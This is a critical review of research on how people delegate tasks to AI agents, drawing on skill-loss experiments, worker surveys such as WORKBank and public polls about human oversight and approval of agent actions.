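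The study was small, its participants were very similar, and it measured each attitude with a single question. The email task was the only one with its combination of privacy, stakes and reversibility, so anything else unusual about it could have affected the ratings. It also had the lowest success rating, which may explain some of the drop in trust. Everyone did the tasks in the same order. Most importantly, this version of OpenClaw sent emails without showing them first, and an agent that displayed a draft might have produced little regret. Pochampally and colleagues expect less technical users to be at least as cautious, and the reaction to be stronger with real accounts. Both predictions are plausible, but the study did not test them.

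Eighteen of the students considered OpenClaw riskier than an ordinary chatbot and 14 considered it more capable, but none ruled out using it. Fifteen wanted better previews before it acted. In a screening survey of 64 students, 42 per cent were comfortable sharing control with the system, while only 6 per cent preferred full delegation and 5 per cent preferred full manual control.

Participants in the study by He and colleagues saw something like the previews these students asked for, and still could not tell flawed plans from sound ones. But previews are most useful to people who would recognise a mistake in them. A student checking an email to her own professor knows what she wants to say, which gives her an advantage over someone checking a numbered plan for an unfamiliar system. A later experiment with 1,053 testers examined approval prompts themselves.

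### Does delegation cost skill?

Recognising mistakes in code or medical images takes training and practice, and people may get less of both if AI does the work. Maes was content never to learn about cars as long as she could call a mechanic. That is reasonable for someone who only wants the car fixed, but not for someone whose job is to check the mechanic's work.

The clearest evidence about programmers comes from Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn Trio with or without an AI assistant. Trio is a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once, and none of the programmers had used it before. Both groups could search the Web and had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. The assistant, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could write complete solutions on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

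The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27. Shen and Tamkin call this a difference of 17 per cent, though 4.15 points is closer to 15 per cent of the total. Anthropic, which supported the research and sells a coding agent, gives the average scores as 50 per cent for the AI group and 67 per cent for the other group. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, and nobody with AI did.

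The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The typical programmer without AI had run into three errors while working, compared with one for those with AI, and Shen and Tamkin think people learned by fixing those errors. If so, using AI weakened the skill people most need to supervise it.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group to see how people had used the assistant. Four people had it write all the code and pasted in the answers. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39 per cent. Another four kept asking it to check or repair their code. They took 31 minutes and scored 24 per cent. Seven asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. Two others had the assistant write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and also did well.

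Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned only access to the assistant, and people chose for themselves how to use it, so the experiment does not establish that delegation is harmful or that asking questions is safe. The seven who asked about concepts may have been better or more curious programmers to begin with. The groups also had only two to seven people, so one unusual person could shift an average a long way.

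Because participants were randomly assigned, the experiment supports the conclusion that access to AI reduced what they learned in about an hour. It can't show whether the gap lasts, or whether it would appear at a company where people had to keep using Trio. Participants received a flat fee and were told to work fast, so they had little reason to study. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a larger effect than their chatbot because agents require less from the user, but they did not test an agent.

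In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about a quarter still did. The researchers had to switch recruitment platforms and record participants' screens to get a clean comparison.

Larger experiments on simpler skills had similar results. The main experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) had a final sample of 585 people, who worked through 11 fraction problems either alone or with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 71 per cent of these, compared with 77 per cent for the others. In a smaller experiment on reading comprehension, people who had used AI scored 76 per cent, compared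 with 89 per cent for the others, and also skipped more questions. On fractions, the difference in skipping was too small to rule out chance.

In the fractions experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65 per cent of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who had worked alone. The two groups had similar scores on a test beforehand, which makes it less likely that the answer-seekers were worse at fractions, but they may still have cared less. Liu and colleagues tested everyone within minutes, so some of the effect could be a brief loss of momentum.

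The evidence for lasting effects is stronger in schools. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, describes a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school students. A basic GPT-4 tutor raised their scores on practice problems by 48 per cent but lowered their scores on a later exam without AI by 17 per cent. A version of the tutor with safeguards for learning did less harm. In another trial in the review, 968 people practised empathic communication while the AI only evaluated and guided them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation, a large effect. The effect on skill appears to depend heavily on whether the person or the software does the practising.

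These experiments concern skills that people were still learning or had just practised. Established experts might be safer because they have less to learn, or they might lose skills that depend on constant use. The best-known evidence comes from doctors who examine the bowel with a camera to find growths that may become cancer. Some now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced it. They compared only examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The margin of error for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

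A fall of this size could affect patients, but the study had no control group, so another change over the same months, such as in the mix of patients, may explain it. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Budzyń and colleagues wrote only that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

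In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, this share changed little, from 28.3 per cent before AI to 26.7 with it and 27.2 after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, their rate after AI was no better than their rate before it. AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but they seem to have learned little from it.

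The Norwegian study makes a large, permanent loss of skill less likely. For experienced doctors, its margin of error runs from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a growth to a 12 per cent rise, whereas the best estimate in Poland was a 31 per cent fall. A smaller loss is still possible. The Norwegian study had no control group either, and three of its less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Doctors who were still gaining experience may have improved enough to hide some loss.

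The two studies can both be right because they measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they examined others without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may fade once doctors stop using the AI. That is only partly reassuring, since hospitals that buy such systems usually mean to keep them, and doctors most need the skill when the system fails. In both countries, the doctor still moved the camera, watched the whole examination and decided what to remove. The AI was much closer to a tool than to an agent, so these results are little evidence of what would happen to the skills of someone who delegated the whole task.

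## What workers say they want automated

Experiments on delegation cover only a few tasks at a time, so researchers have mostly used surveys to learn which parts of a whole job people would hand over. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, made the first systematic attempt. They listed 100 tasks, from diagnosing flu to reading a child a bedtime story, and proposed four factors that might affect delegation: motivation, difficulty, risk and trust in the AI. About 1,000 Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, each rated one task. They could choose to do it alone, lead with help from AI, let the AI lead with help from a person, or automate it fully. The most common choice was to lead with help, and no task's average rating favored full automation. Trust in the AI's ability was the best predictor of the choice, with a correlation of 0.52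 for tasks people would do themselves and 0.59 for tasks they would give to an expert. Risk and motivation did not correlate significantly with the choice after Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests they ran. People also disagreed widely about the same task, and two of the most contentious were cleaning the house and breaking up with a partner.

### How the WORKBank survey worked

Six years later, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers about their own jobs for *Future of Work with AI Agents*. Between January and May 2025, the workers rated tasks they had done themselves, covering 844 tasks in 104 occupations, and 52 AI experts rated the same tasks. The resulting database, WORKBank, takes its tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what each occupation involves. The researchers used a language model to select tasks that workers could do on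 a computer. Most participants came from the online platforms Prolific and Upwork, and the rest from LinkedIn and flyers. Their mix of industries was close to that of the US workforce, but they were somewhat younger.

Each worker began with a short spoken interview of five open questions about what they did, which tasks took up their time, what software they used, how they did their three most time-consuming tasks, and how they imagined using AI. Shao and colleagues thought people would reflect more naturally when speaking than when typing, and would then rate tasks with their real working day in mind.

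Workers answered the questions in a fixed order. They first rated how much they would worry about losing their job if an AI could do the task completely, and how much they enjoyed the task, leaving salary aside. They were then asked to suppose that an AI "can do this task for you completely" and answer the main question: "how much do you want an AI to do it for you?" The scale was 1 (not at all), 2 (slightly), 3 (moderately), 4 (a lot) and 5 (entirely).

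Another question used the Human Agency Scale, which Shao and colleagues devised to describe, in five levels, how much a person takes part in a task done with AI. The examples below for each level come from occupations where that level was the most common rating among experts (for H1) or workers (for the other levels).

| Level | The person's part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | None | Software rebooks a travel agent's customer after a cancelled flight |
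| H2 | A little input, for the best result | Software transcribes a doctor's dictation and asks the transcriptionist about an unclear drug name |
| H3 | Equal partnership, which does better than either alone | A lawyer and the software take turns drafting and revising a contract |
| H4 | Input without which the AI would fail | Software searches a bank's records, and a financial examiner decides what breaks the rules |
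| H5 | Continuous involvement | An editor plans an issue of a magazine and directs the software throughout |

The levels are numbered in the opposite direction to Sheridan and Verplank's scale, on which level 1 leaves everything to the person. Shao and colleagues treat H1 and H2 as automation and H3 to H5 as augmentation, and they do not consider a higher level better.

### Which tasks workers would hand over

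Workers favoured automation for 46.1 per cent of the tasks, meaning that the average rating was above 3. Few tasks drew strong feelings either way, with 7.1 per cent averaging 4 or more and 6.2 per cent averaging 2 or less. Only a rating of 1 refuses automation outright, so a task averaging 2.5 counts as one that workers did not favour automating, even though their average answer was between "slightly" and "moderately" wanting an AI to do it.

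Tax preparers' scheduling of client appointments had the highest average rating, at 5. Keeping files about emergency calls (4.67), correcting past errors in people's pay (4.60) and converting files for printing or the Web (4.50) came next. The lowest ratings went to tracing customers' lost baggage and contacting potential vendors (both 1.50), followed by writing stories and articles as an editor (1.60). Graphic designers gave 1.78 to creating designs. Much of the list is consistent with people wanting to keep creative and social work and delegate the rest. Exceptions include librarians, who gave 1.67 to cataloguing, and accountants, who gave 1.75 to examining financial records.

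Workers who answered 3 or higher could tick reasons from a list. In 69.4 per cent of cases, they said automation would free up time for higher-value work. They said the task was repetitive or tedious in 46.6 per cent of cases, that automation would improve quality in 46.6 per cent, and that the task was stressful or draining in 25.5 per cent. But workers often don't control how the freed time is used, since an employer may fill it with more of the same work.

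In the spoken interviews, 28 per cent of workers expressed fear or other negative feelings about using AI. Of these, 45 per cent did not trust its accuracy or ability, 23 per cent feared for their jobs and 16.3 per cent thought it lacked human qualities. Stanford HAI's news summary, *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), wrongly gives the 45 per cent as a share of everyone surveyed, when it applies only to those with negative feelings, or about one worker in eight. Resistance was strongest in arts, design and media, where only 17.1 per cent of tasks had an average rating above 3. One art director wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but wanted "no content creation" from it.

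The ranking of individual tasks is much less reliable than it looks, and many tasks near the top or bottom are probably there partly by chance. Shao and colleagues found that, after allowing for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, only about 5 per cent of the remaining variation in ratings was between tasks. The rest was between people rating the same task. The 7,016 ratings amount to at most about eight per task, and only ten tax preparers took part. By the paper's estimates, the average of eight ratings would typically be off by about 0.4 points because of who happened to answer, while the true differences between tasks have a standard deviation of only about 0.26 points.

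When Shao and colleagues repeated the analysis on 238 tasks with clearer ratings, differences between tasks accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation. But they had selected these tasks because raters agreed about them and their averages were far from the middle, so a higher figure was almost guaranteed. The overall finding, that workers favour automating roughly half of their computer tasks, is more reliable than any claim about a single task. Given the 5 per cent figure, a company that automates a task for a whole department will please some of its staff and annoy others who do exactly the same work.

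### Why people disagree about the same task

*Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* offers one explanation for these disagreements. Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) had 202 US workers rate 171 tasks, using the WORKBank question about automation. They also asked the workers how much they agreed with five statements based on anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", such as that the task feels pointless or is done only to satisfy bureaucracy or appearances. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived pointlessness was associated with a 0.39-point increase in the desire for automation.

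Ghia and colleagues controlled for the task, so differences between tasks alone don't explain their result. Among people who did the same task, those who found it more pointless were more eager to have it automated. They also thought it would need less collaboration from them, and they cared less about whether the AI could explain itself. The survey can't show that finding a task pointless makes people want it automated, because the same people answered both sets of questions at the same time, and someone who dislikes a task may rate it badly on everything.

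*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for concern that AI may take over work people enjoy, not just work they find pointless. The study covered 202 workers and 171 tasks, and ranked the tasks by how closely they matched inventions described in AI patents. Workers associated the closest matches with more creativity, happiness and freedom. The tasks that matched less closely involved more personal contact and emotional awareness. However, patents only show what inventors are working on, and an AI that could help with an enjoyable task need not take it away.

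### How much involvement workers want

Workers in 47 of the 104 occupations chose equal partnership (H3) most often on the Human Agency Scale. Experts rated how much human involvement each task required given current technology. Workers and experts agreed on 26.9 per cent of tasks, and workers chose a higher level on 47.5 per cent. *Future of Work with AI Agents*, the Stanford SALT Lab's project website, reports that workers chose a level two above the experts' on 16.4 per cent of tasks. Financial examiners mostly chose H4 for their own work, while experts mostly chose H1.

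Shao and colleagues describe this as a gap between the involvement workers want and what is technically necessary, and they expect it to cause friction as AI improves. But the question asked workers "how much of your collaboration would be needed to complete this task effectively", not how much they wanted. A financial examiner who answered H4 may have thought that an AI working alone would get the job wrong. She may also have been right, since she knew financial examination better than the AI experts did. The experts agreed with each other only moderately, scoring 0.51 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

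The figures also imply that on about a quarter of tasks, workers chose a lower level of human involvement than the experts thought necessary. Aerospace engineers, for example, most often chose H3 for their work, while experts chose H5. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) has since asked people a similar collaboration question about everyday tasks.

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined how people divide work with AI in practice, applying the scale to 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from April and May 2026. A language model did the scoring so that no researcher had to read private conversations. It rated 72 per cent of them at H4, where the person leads and the AI assists, and 18.2 per cent at H1 or H2. People gave up the most control when making presentations, where 58.7 per cent of conversations were at H1 or H2, and very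 little when seeking personal medical guidance, where 4.9 per cent were.

The apparent preference for tools may partly reflect the sample, which leaves out Claude's agent products, where someone who wanted to delegate a whole task would probably go. People also tended to give the chatbot loosely stated goals and ask for the entire result at once, which is closer to how one instructs an agent. Most conversations were human-led because people then reworked the output or asked for changes. The scoring was checked against human judgement on only ten conversations for each thing measured.

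### The four zones

Shao and colleagues sorted the tasks into four zones by combining the workers' wishes with the experts' ratings of what AI could do in early 2025.

| Zone | Workers want it automated | AI can do it | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Light | Yes | Yes | 43.1% |
| Red Light | No | Yes | 31.6% |
| R&D Opportunity | Yes | No | 12.7% |
| Low Priority | No | No | 12.6% |

The two zones with high desire contain 55.8 per cent of tasks, compared with the 46.1 per cent that workers favoured automating. The figures probably differ because a task with an average of exactly 3 counts as wanted in the map but not in the headline figure. If so, about one task in ten has an average of exactly 3.

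Shao and colleagues tested whether investors were following workers' wishes. They used a language model to match 1,723 AI companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator to the tasks those companies' customers do. They found that 41 per cent of the matches were in the Red Light and Low Priority zones, and they call this a critical mismatch.

But those two zones contain 44.2 per cent of all the tasks, so a start-up that picked its tasks at random would land there slightly more often. The paper also reports no significant difference between zones in the number of companies per task. The evidence therefore suggests that start-ups pay little attention to what workers want, rather than that they favour automation workers don't want. A match between a company and a task shows only that the company sells to people who do the task. A firm that makes drawing software for graphic designers would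 match the task of creating designs, even if its product is a tool that leaves every decision to the designer.

### What has changed since early 2025

The experts' ratings are the most outdated part of WORKBank. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 65 difficult assignments based on duties that WORKBank's workers wanted to delegate. In one, the agent does a reporter's fact-checking by comparing several years of water-quality data with official guidance. Claude Opus 4, released as the survey ended, scored 21.9 per cent. A year later, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 45.9 per cent with the same supporting software. An agent gets credit for a chain of reasoning only if every step passes, so a score of 45.9 per cent does not mean that the agent failed at more than half of the assignments.

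Models have improved again since then, but a November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* found that none of the six models tested, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, did Epoch's own work as well as Epoch would require of an employee.

As AI improves, tasks move from R&D Opportunity to Green Light and from Low Priority to Red Light. If AI could do everything on the list and workers' wishes stayed the same, 56 per cent of tasks would be in the Green Light zone and 44 per cent in the Red Light. But those wishes may change, because distrust of AI's accuracy was the most common worry in the interviews.

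Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard tried to separate such worries from objections of principle. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* reports that they asked 2,357 US adults to judge a range of occupations. According to Allwork.Space's *Americans Support AI Taking 30% of Jobs, According to New Study* (2026), participants accepted automation in 30 per cent of occupations, and in 58 per cent if AI did the work better and more cheaply. They still resisted it in jobs that depend on care, trust or human meaning. Most of these judgements concerned other people's jobs, so they are only indirect evidence of what workers would accept in their own.

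Fear of losing one's job may also hold the ratings down. Workers who worried more about replacement wanted less automation, though the correlation was weak (−0.22). The correlation with enjoyment of the task was slightly stronger (−0.28). The survey raised both subjects just before the main question, which may have increased their influence on the ratings. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that the average US worker sees a 20 per cent chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, although job postings and layoffs in the more exposed occupations had not changed significantly. A worker who badly wants to stop doing payroll corrections may still answer "slightly" because they are most of what she is paid for, and she might answer differently if her employer guaranteed her job.

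Wanting an imagined system is also different from choosing a real one. The question described an AI that could do the task completely, but left out its price, who would be responsible for its mistakes and whether the worker could take the task back. Some workers probably accepted the premise, while others pictured a chatbot they already used. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) makes the related criticism that studies of preferences examine what workers want AI to do, while workers whose employers have already deployed it must work within whatever authority and accountability came with it.

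A second round of the survey would show how much workers' wishes have changed. The project's website lists follow-up work up to May 2026, including JobBench, but no second round. All the surveys described here sampled people in the US, and workers in countries with stronger job protection or less office work might well answer differently.

### What workers report doing

In July 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed US adults for Epoch AI about ten common work tasks. It drew them from a panel recruited by randomly sampling home addresses, so they represent the workforce better than volunteers from online platforms do. The margin of error for the full sample is three percentage points (Ipsos, 2026).

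Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that 20 per cent of workers said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. The most common was analysing data, which 7.1 per cent of workers mentioned. This is delegation in Maes's sense, except that the software replaces the assistant, not the person giving the instructions. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* reports an earlier survey, from March, that instead asked how AI had changed the tasks people did themselves.

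AI still rarely does most of a task. Among people who design computer systems or software, 10 per cent said AI did all or nearly all of that work. The figure was below 7 per cent for each of the other nine tasks. Workers reported saving time on 37 per cent of tasks where AI did part of the work and 53 per cent of those where it did most or all. Delegating more of a task might save more time, or people might delegate more where AI works well. About one AI-assisted task in six took longer than before.

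Workers also said that they used 66 per cent of AI outputs with minor edits or none, including 6 per cent that they left unchanged. They reworked or redid only 5 per cent. These answers come from a minority of the sample, since only 469 of the 1,103 workers had used AI for work in the past week, according to Epoch AI's *Employer-provided AI by occupation*. Light editing might mean that the output was good or that nobody looked at it closely. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people left flawed plans alone because the plans looked fine, and a survey of how much people edit would have counted those plans as successes.

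Epoch AI's 20 per cent is a share of workers and WORKBank's 46.1 per cent is a share of tasks, so the two figures do not show that workers have received less than half of the automation they want. Shao and colleagues also asked about people's own tasks and an AI that could do them completely, whereas Epoch AI's figure concerns existing AI and work that used to belong to someone else. A manager who once sent her sales figures to a contractor and now gives them to a chatbot counts towards the 20 per cent, whatever the contractor wanted and even if she would hate to automate any of her own work.

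Record-keeping appears repeatedly among the tasks that WORKBank's workers most wanted to hand over, from logs of completed work to records of oil drilling. Yet of the ten tasks in Epoch AI's survey, maintaining records had the lowest rate of AI use. Only 25 per cent of the people who do it use AI for it, compared with 57 per cent for designing software. This is possibly because records usually sit in an employer's own systems, which a chatbot can't open and an agent may enter only with the employer's permission. A clerk would need that permission to let an agent update the payroll, but not to ask a chatbot to improve an email.

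## What the public says it would delegate in everyday life

People can decide for themselves whether to let an agent handle everyday tasks such as planning a holiday. The most detailed evidence about such tasks comes from *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, for which Sarah Wheeler and colleagues at universities in the United States and Germany surveyed 289 US adults between April and July 2026. All the participants had used AI before. The researchers first recruited among their own contacts, then used Prolific when they found too few people, and paid each participant $10.

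The survey described 45 tasks, five in each of nine areas of life. Each participant rated one randomly chosen task from every area, which produced 2,601 ratings. The main question closely followed WORKBank's: if an AI could do the task completely, "how much of the task would you want it to do?" Answers ranged from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

| Area | Average wish for automation | Examples of tasks |
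|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | Booking flights and hotels, writing a packing list |
| Communication | 2.37 | Drafting messages, translating, scheduling appointments |
| Learning | 2.26 | Practising a language, making flashcards |
| Household | 2.09 | Finding recipes, adjusting the heating |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | Tracking a budget, cancelling unused subscriptions |
| Work | 1.96 | Sorting job applicants, preparing expense claims |
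| Physical health | 1.95 | Interpreting symptoms, keeping track of medication |
| Creative work | 1.93 | Writing stories or articles, editing videos |
| Mental health | 1.51 | Keeping a journal, finding ways to cope with stress |

Mental health is the outlier among the nine areas. People wanted AI to do none of the task in 31.8 per cent of mental health ratings, compared with 10.4 per cent of travel ratings. The average ratings for the other eight areas are within half a point of each other, while individual ratings typically differ from the overall average by about 1.3 points. With 289 ratings per area, the 0.03-point gap between travel and communication could easily be due to chance, and so could the order of work, physical health and creative work.

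The averages also depend on which five tasks represent each area. Communication had the largest share of people who wanted AI to do everything (25.3 per cent), but its tasks included drafting messages, not sending them, as well as translation and dealing with customer service. The result need not conflict with the students' regret when OpenClaw emailed a professor without asking. None of the finance tasks involves paying a bill or buying anything, so the middling score for finance is little evidence about purchases.

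Learning came third, but nobody learns a language by having software do the practising, so some participants can't have taken the question literally. They were probably thinking of help with learning. Participants who did take it literally may have given mental health a lower score, since a person who keeps a journal to understand her own feelings gains nothing if an AI writes it.

Wheeler and colleagues also asked what people would pay for an automated version of each task. The median answer was $10 as a single payment or $5 a month, and 28.8 per cent of the single-payment answers were zero. People most wanted to automate travel tasks, but the median price for these was only $5, compared with $15 for work tasks. People may expect free help with travel because booking sites and map apps already provide it. Respondents did not have to pay the prices they named, and one answer was $200,000,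 so the answers may not reflect what people would actually pay.

### What went with wanting more automation

To find out what distinguished people who wanted more automation, Wheeler and colleagues used a statistical model that estimates how each factor is associated with that preference while holding the others constant. The model also accounted for the task and for participants' age, income, education and general attitude to AI.

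Trust in an AI agent was the factor most strongly associated with wanting automation. For each extra point of trust on a five-point scale, people wanted 0.47 points more automation, so someone at the top of the scale wanted about 1.9 points more than an otherwise similar person at the bottom. People also wanted 0.20 points more for each extra point of preference for the AI to lead when working in a team with a person, and 0.07 points more for each point of expected savings. Those who had already used AI for the task wanted 0.16 points more than those who had not. Each point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling was associated with wanting 0.08 points less automation, a difference of about 0.3 points between the top and bottom of the scale.

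Trust and wanting the AI to lead explain less than these numbers suggest, because the questions about them are nearly the same as the main question. Someone who trusts an agent "to complete this task for you" has nearly said that she would let it do the task. Earlier use is also hard to interpret, because trying AI on a task may make people want more of it, or people who already wanted it may have been the first to try it.

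Trust varied a lot even though the main question told people to suppose that the AI could do the whole task. Either they did not believe this, or they doubted something other than its ability. Lanier feared that agents would serve advertisers. Wheeler and colleagues asked whether the agent would put its provider's business goals ahead of the user's needs, but left the answers out of their model.

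Among people who trusted an agent equally and gave similar answers to the other questions, those who worried more about privacy wanted about as much automation as those who worried less. The estimated effect of privacy concern was 0.003 points, with a margin of error from about −0.04 to 0.04. People did worry about privacy, especially in mental health and personal finance, where concern averaged 3.32 out of 5. But if someone distrusts an agent because it might leak her bank details, her reluctance counts in the model as an effect of low trust, not of privacy concern.

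### Do people want bounded autonomy?

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer bounded autonomy. The trust ratings give this some support, averaging 3.43 for a human-AI team and 3.41 for a human worker, but 3.02 for an AI agent alone.

Wheeler and colleagues rely mainly on answers to an open question about how the AI should perform the task. They put this question only to people who wanted the AI to do at least a little, which excluded the 16 per cent of ratings in which people wanted no automation. One researcher sorted the 2,156 usable answers into eight categories, and an answer could belong to several. People asked for assistance, such as suggestions or explanations, in 66.2 per cent of answers. In 48.0 per cent, people wanted the AI to take an action or produce the result itself, which the researchers call autonomous execution. People asked for both in 25.6 per cent.

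Assistance without autonomous execution was requested by 40.6 per cent, and autonomous execution without assistance by 22.4 per cent, so the largest group wanted something closer to a good tool than to an agent with limits. Only 8.8 per cent of answers, or about 190, included an explicit requirement that the person review the work, approve it or make the final decision. This requirement distinguishes bounded autonomy from ordinary autonomy. One of these participants wanted an AI to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

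The 8.8 per cent figure probably underestimates how many people want oversight, because the question did not mention it. Someone who writes "Help me check things and remind me" may assume that she makes the decisions. The open answers also can't establish a preference for bounded autonomy, since most people did not describe it. They are better evidence that people want different arrangements for different tasks. Autonomous execution appeared in 76.8 per cent of answers about scheduling appointments and 70.4 per cent of those about translation, while assistance appeared in 91.9 per cent of answers about support in emotional distress.

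Even these figures depend on one person's judgement. The researcher who devised the categories also applied them to every answer, discussing ambiguous cases with the team, and nobody sorted the answers a second time to check the results. It is often unclear whether an answer asks for help with a task or for the AI to do it. "Help me schedule and show me why" could be either, and the autonomous execution category includes writing a draft, which a chatbot does on request.

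The participants were also unusually friendly to AI. About 62 per cent had a positive view of it, and 54 per cent used a language model at least daily. Just over half were under 35. By contrast, in a June survey of 3,488 US adults by the Pew Research Center (2026), 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. People who dislike AI might rank the nine areas in the same order, but they would probably give them all lower scores.

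### Control and permission

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports Pew's June 2025 survey of 5,023 US adults. Nearly three-quarters would let AI assist them at least a little with day-to-day tasks, but about six in ten wanted more control over the use of AI in their lives, while 17 per cent were comfortable with the control they had. Pew is a non-profit funded mostly by a charity, the Pew Charitable Trusts, and it recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses.

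The question about control covers much more than software that people choose to use. It includes an employer's system for sorting job applications and an insurer's system for assessing claims, so wanting more control does not necessarily mean preferring tools to agents. A woman who resents both systems might happily give her own agent a credit card, because that agent would be working for her.

The Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public opinion on how to govern AI, asked more directly about agents in the sixth round of its international Global Dialogues surveys. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, its summary of the results, reports that about eight in ten of more than a thousand participants preferred AI that asks permission before acting in high-stakes settings, even if this made it slower. The examples were handling money, suggesting medical actions and organising family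 logistics. Three-quarters considered automatic refunds very important when an AI makes a financial mistake, and most held the builders primarily accountable, ahead of users or regulators. The summary omits the exact questions and how participants were recruited, so it is hard to tell how well the participants represent any country's population.

The question on which eight in ten agreed specified high stakes, where, under Horvitz's rule, software should also ask unless it is almost certain. Someone in that majority could easily still want an agent to write packing lists and reorder detergent without asking. The only drawback mentioned in the question was slower speed. People might answer differently if they were asked to imagine reading forty requests a day, most of them trivial.

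The Collective Intelligence Project developed this round with the organisers of a Stanford-led forum on AI agents held in November 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash also took part, all of which have a commercial interest in agents that people accept (partners listed in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*). The forum was a deliberative poll, in which people read briefings, question experts and discuss the issues in small groups before giving their opinions. In an ordinary survey, people may be thinking about agents for the first time. Academics and civil society groups checked the briefings for accuracy and balance.

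The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the 503 participants, from the United States and India, favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about using them for medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if agents had safeguards, such as requiring the user's final approval. They also wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking them about it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that they preferred this to having agents infer their norms from their location or language. Shneiderman likewise distrusted software that guessed what users wanted.

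Neither summary gives percentages for these results, so they show the direction of opinion but not how many people held it. The experiment by He and colleagues suggests that the safeguard participants asked for may protect them less than they expect.

### How many people say they already delegate

The largest of these surveys, EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026), covers 18,152 people in 23 markets. EY is an accounting and consulting firm that advises companies on AI, and one of its divisions conducted the survey. The survey found that 16 per cent of respondents had used AI that acted on their behalf without human intervention in the previous six months. Ten per cent had used an agent to buy products, 11 per cent had let AI refill a shopping cart and pay, 11 per cent had let it handle banking tasks, and 9 per cent had ridden in a self-driving vehicle.

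These figures are surprisingly high, and the overlap between them seems odd. If the 16 per cent are those who ticked at least one of the four boxes, they ticked about two and a half on average. A small group of enthusiasts may use agents for many tasks, or some people may have ticked boxes carelessly. Others may have counted repeat orders or automatic bill payments, which involve no AI. The Collective Intelligence Project, by contrast, calls financial delegation "nearly nonexistent" among its participants.

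EY also gave every market equal weight, so New Zealand counts as much as India and the 16 per cent is not a share of the world's population. The share was 24 per cent in eight "Pioneer" markets, including India, Brazil and South Korea, and 11 to 13 per cent elsewhere. But EY chose the pioneers partly for their use of autonomous AI, so their share was bound to be higher.

EY's main message is that people say they distrust AI but use it anyway. Its press release, *Autonomous AI is no longer theoretical* (2026), cites the 16 per cent alongside the 66 per cent who consider human oversight essential. The two shares add up to only 82 per cent, so these could be entirely different people, and the figures don't show that anyone said one thing and did another.

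The survey's questions about future scenarios are more informative because they let people choose among an agent, an assistant and no AI. The table gives the percentages for seven of the ten scenarios.

| Scenario | AI acts by itself | AI assists | Would not use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redeeming discounts and loyalty offers | 36 | 45 | 18 |
| Resolving customer service or billing problems | 34 | 41 | 25 |
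| Home security | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Shopping online for household items | 19 | 46 | 36 |
| Driving | 19 | 58 | 24 |
| Attending online meetings as a digital avatar | 19 | 30 | 51 |
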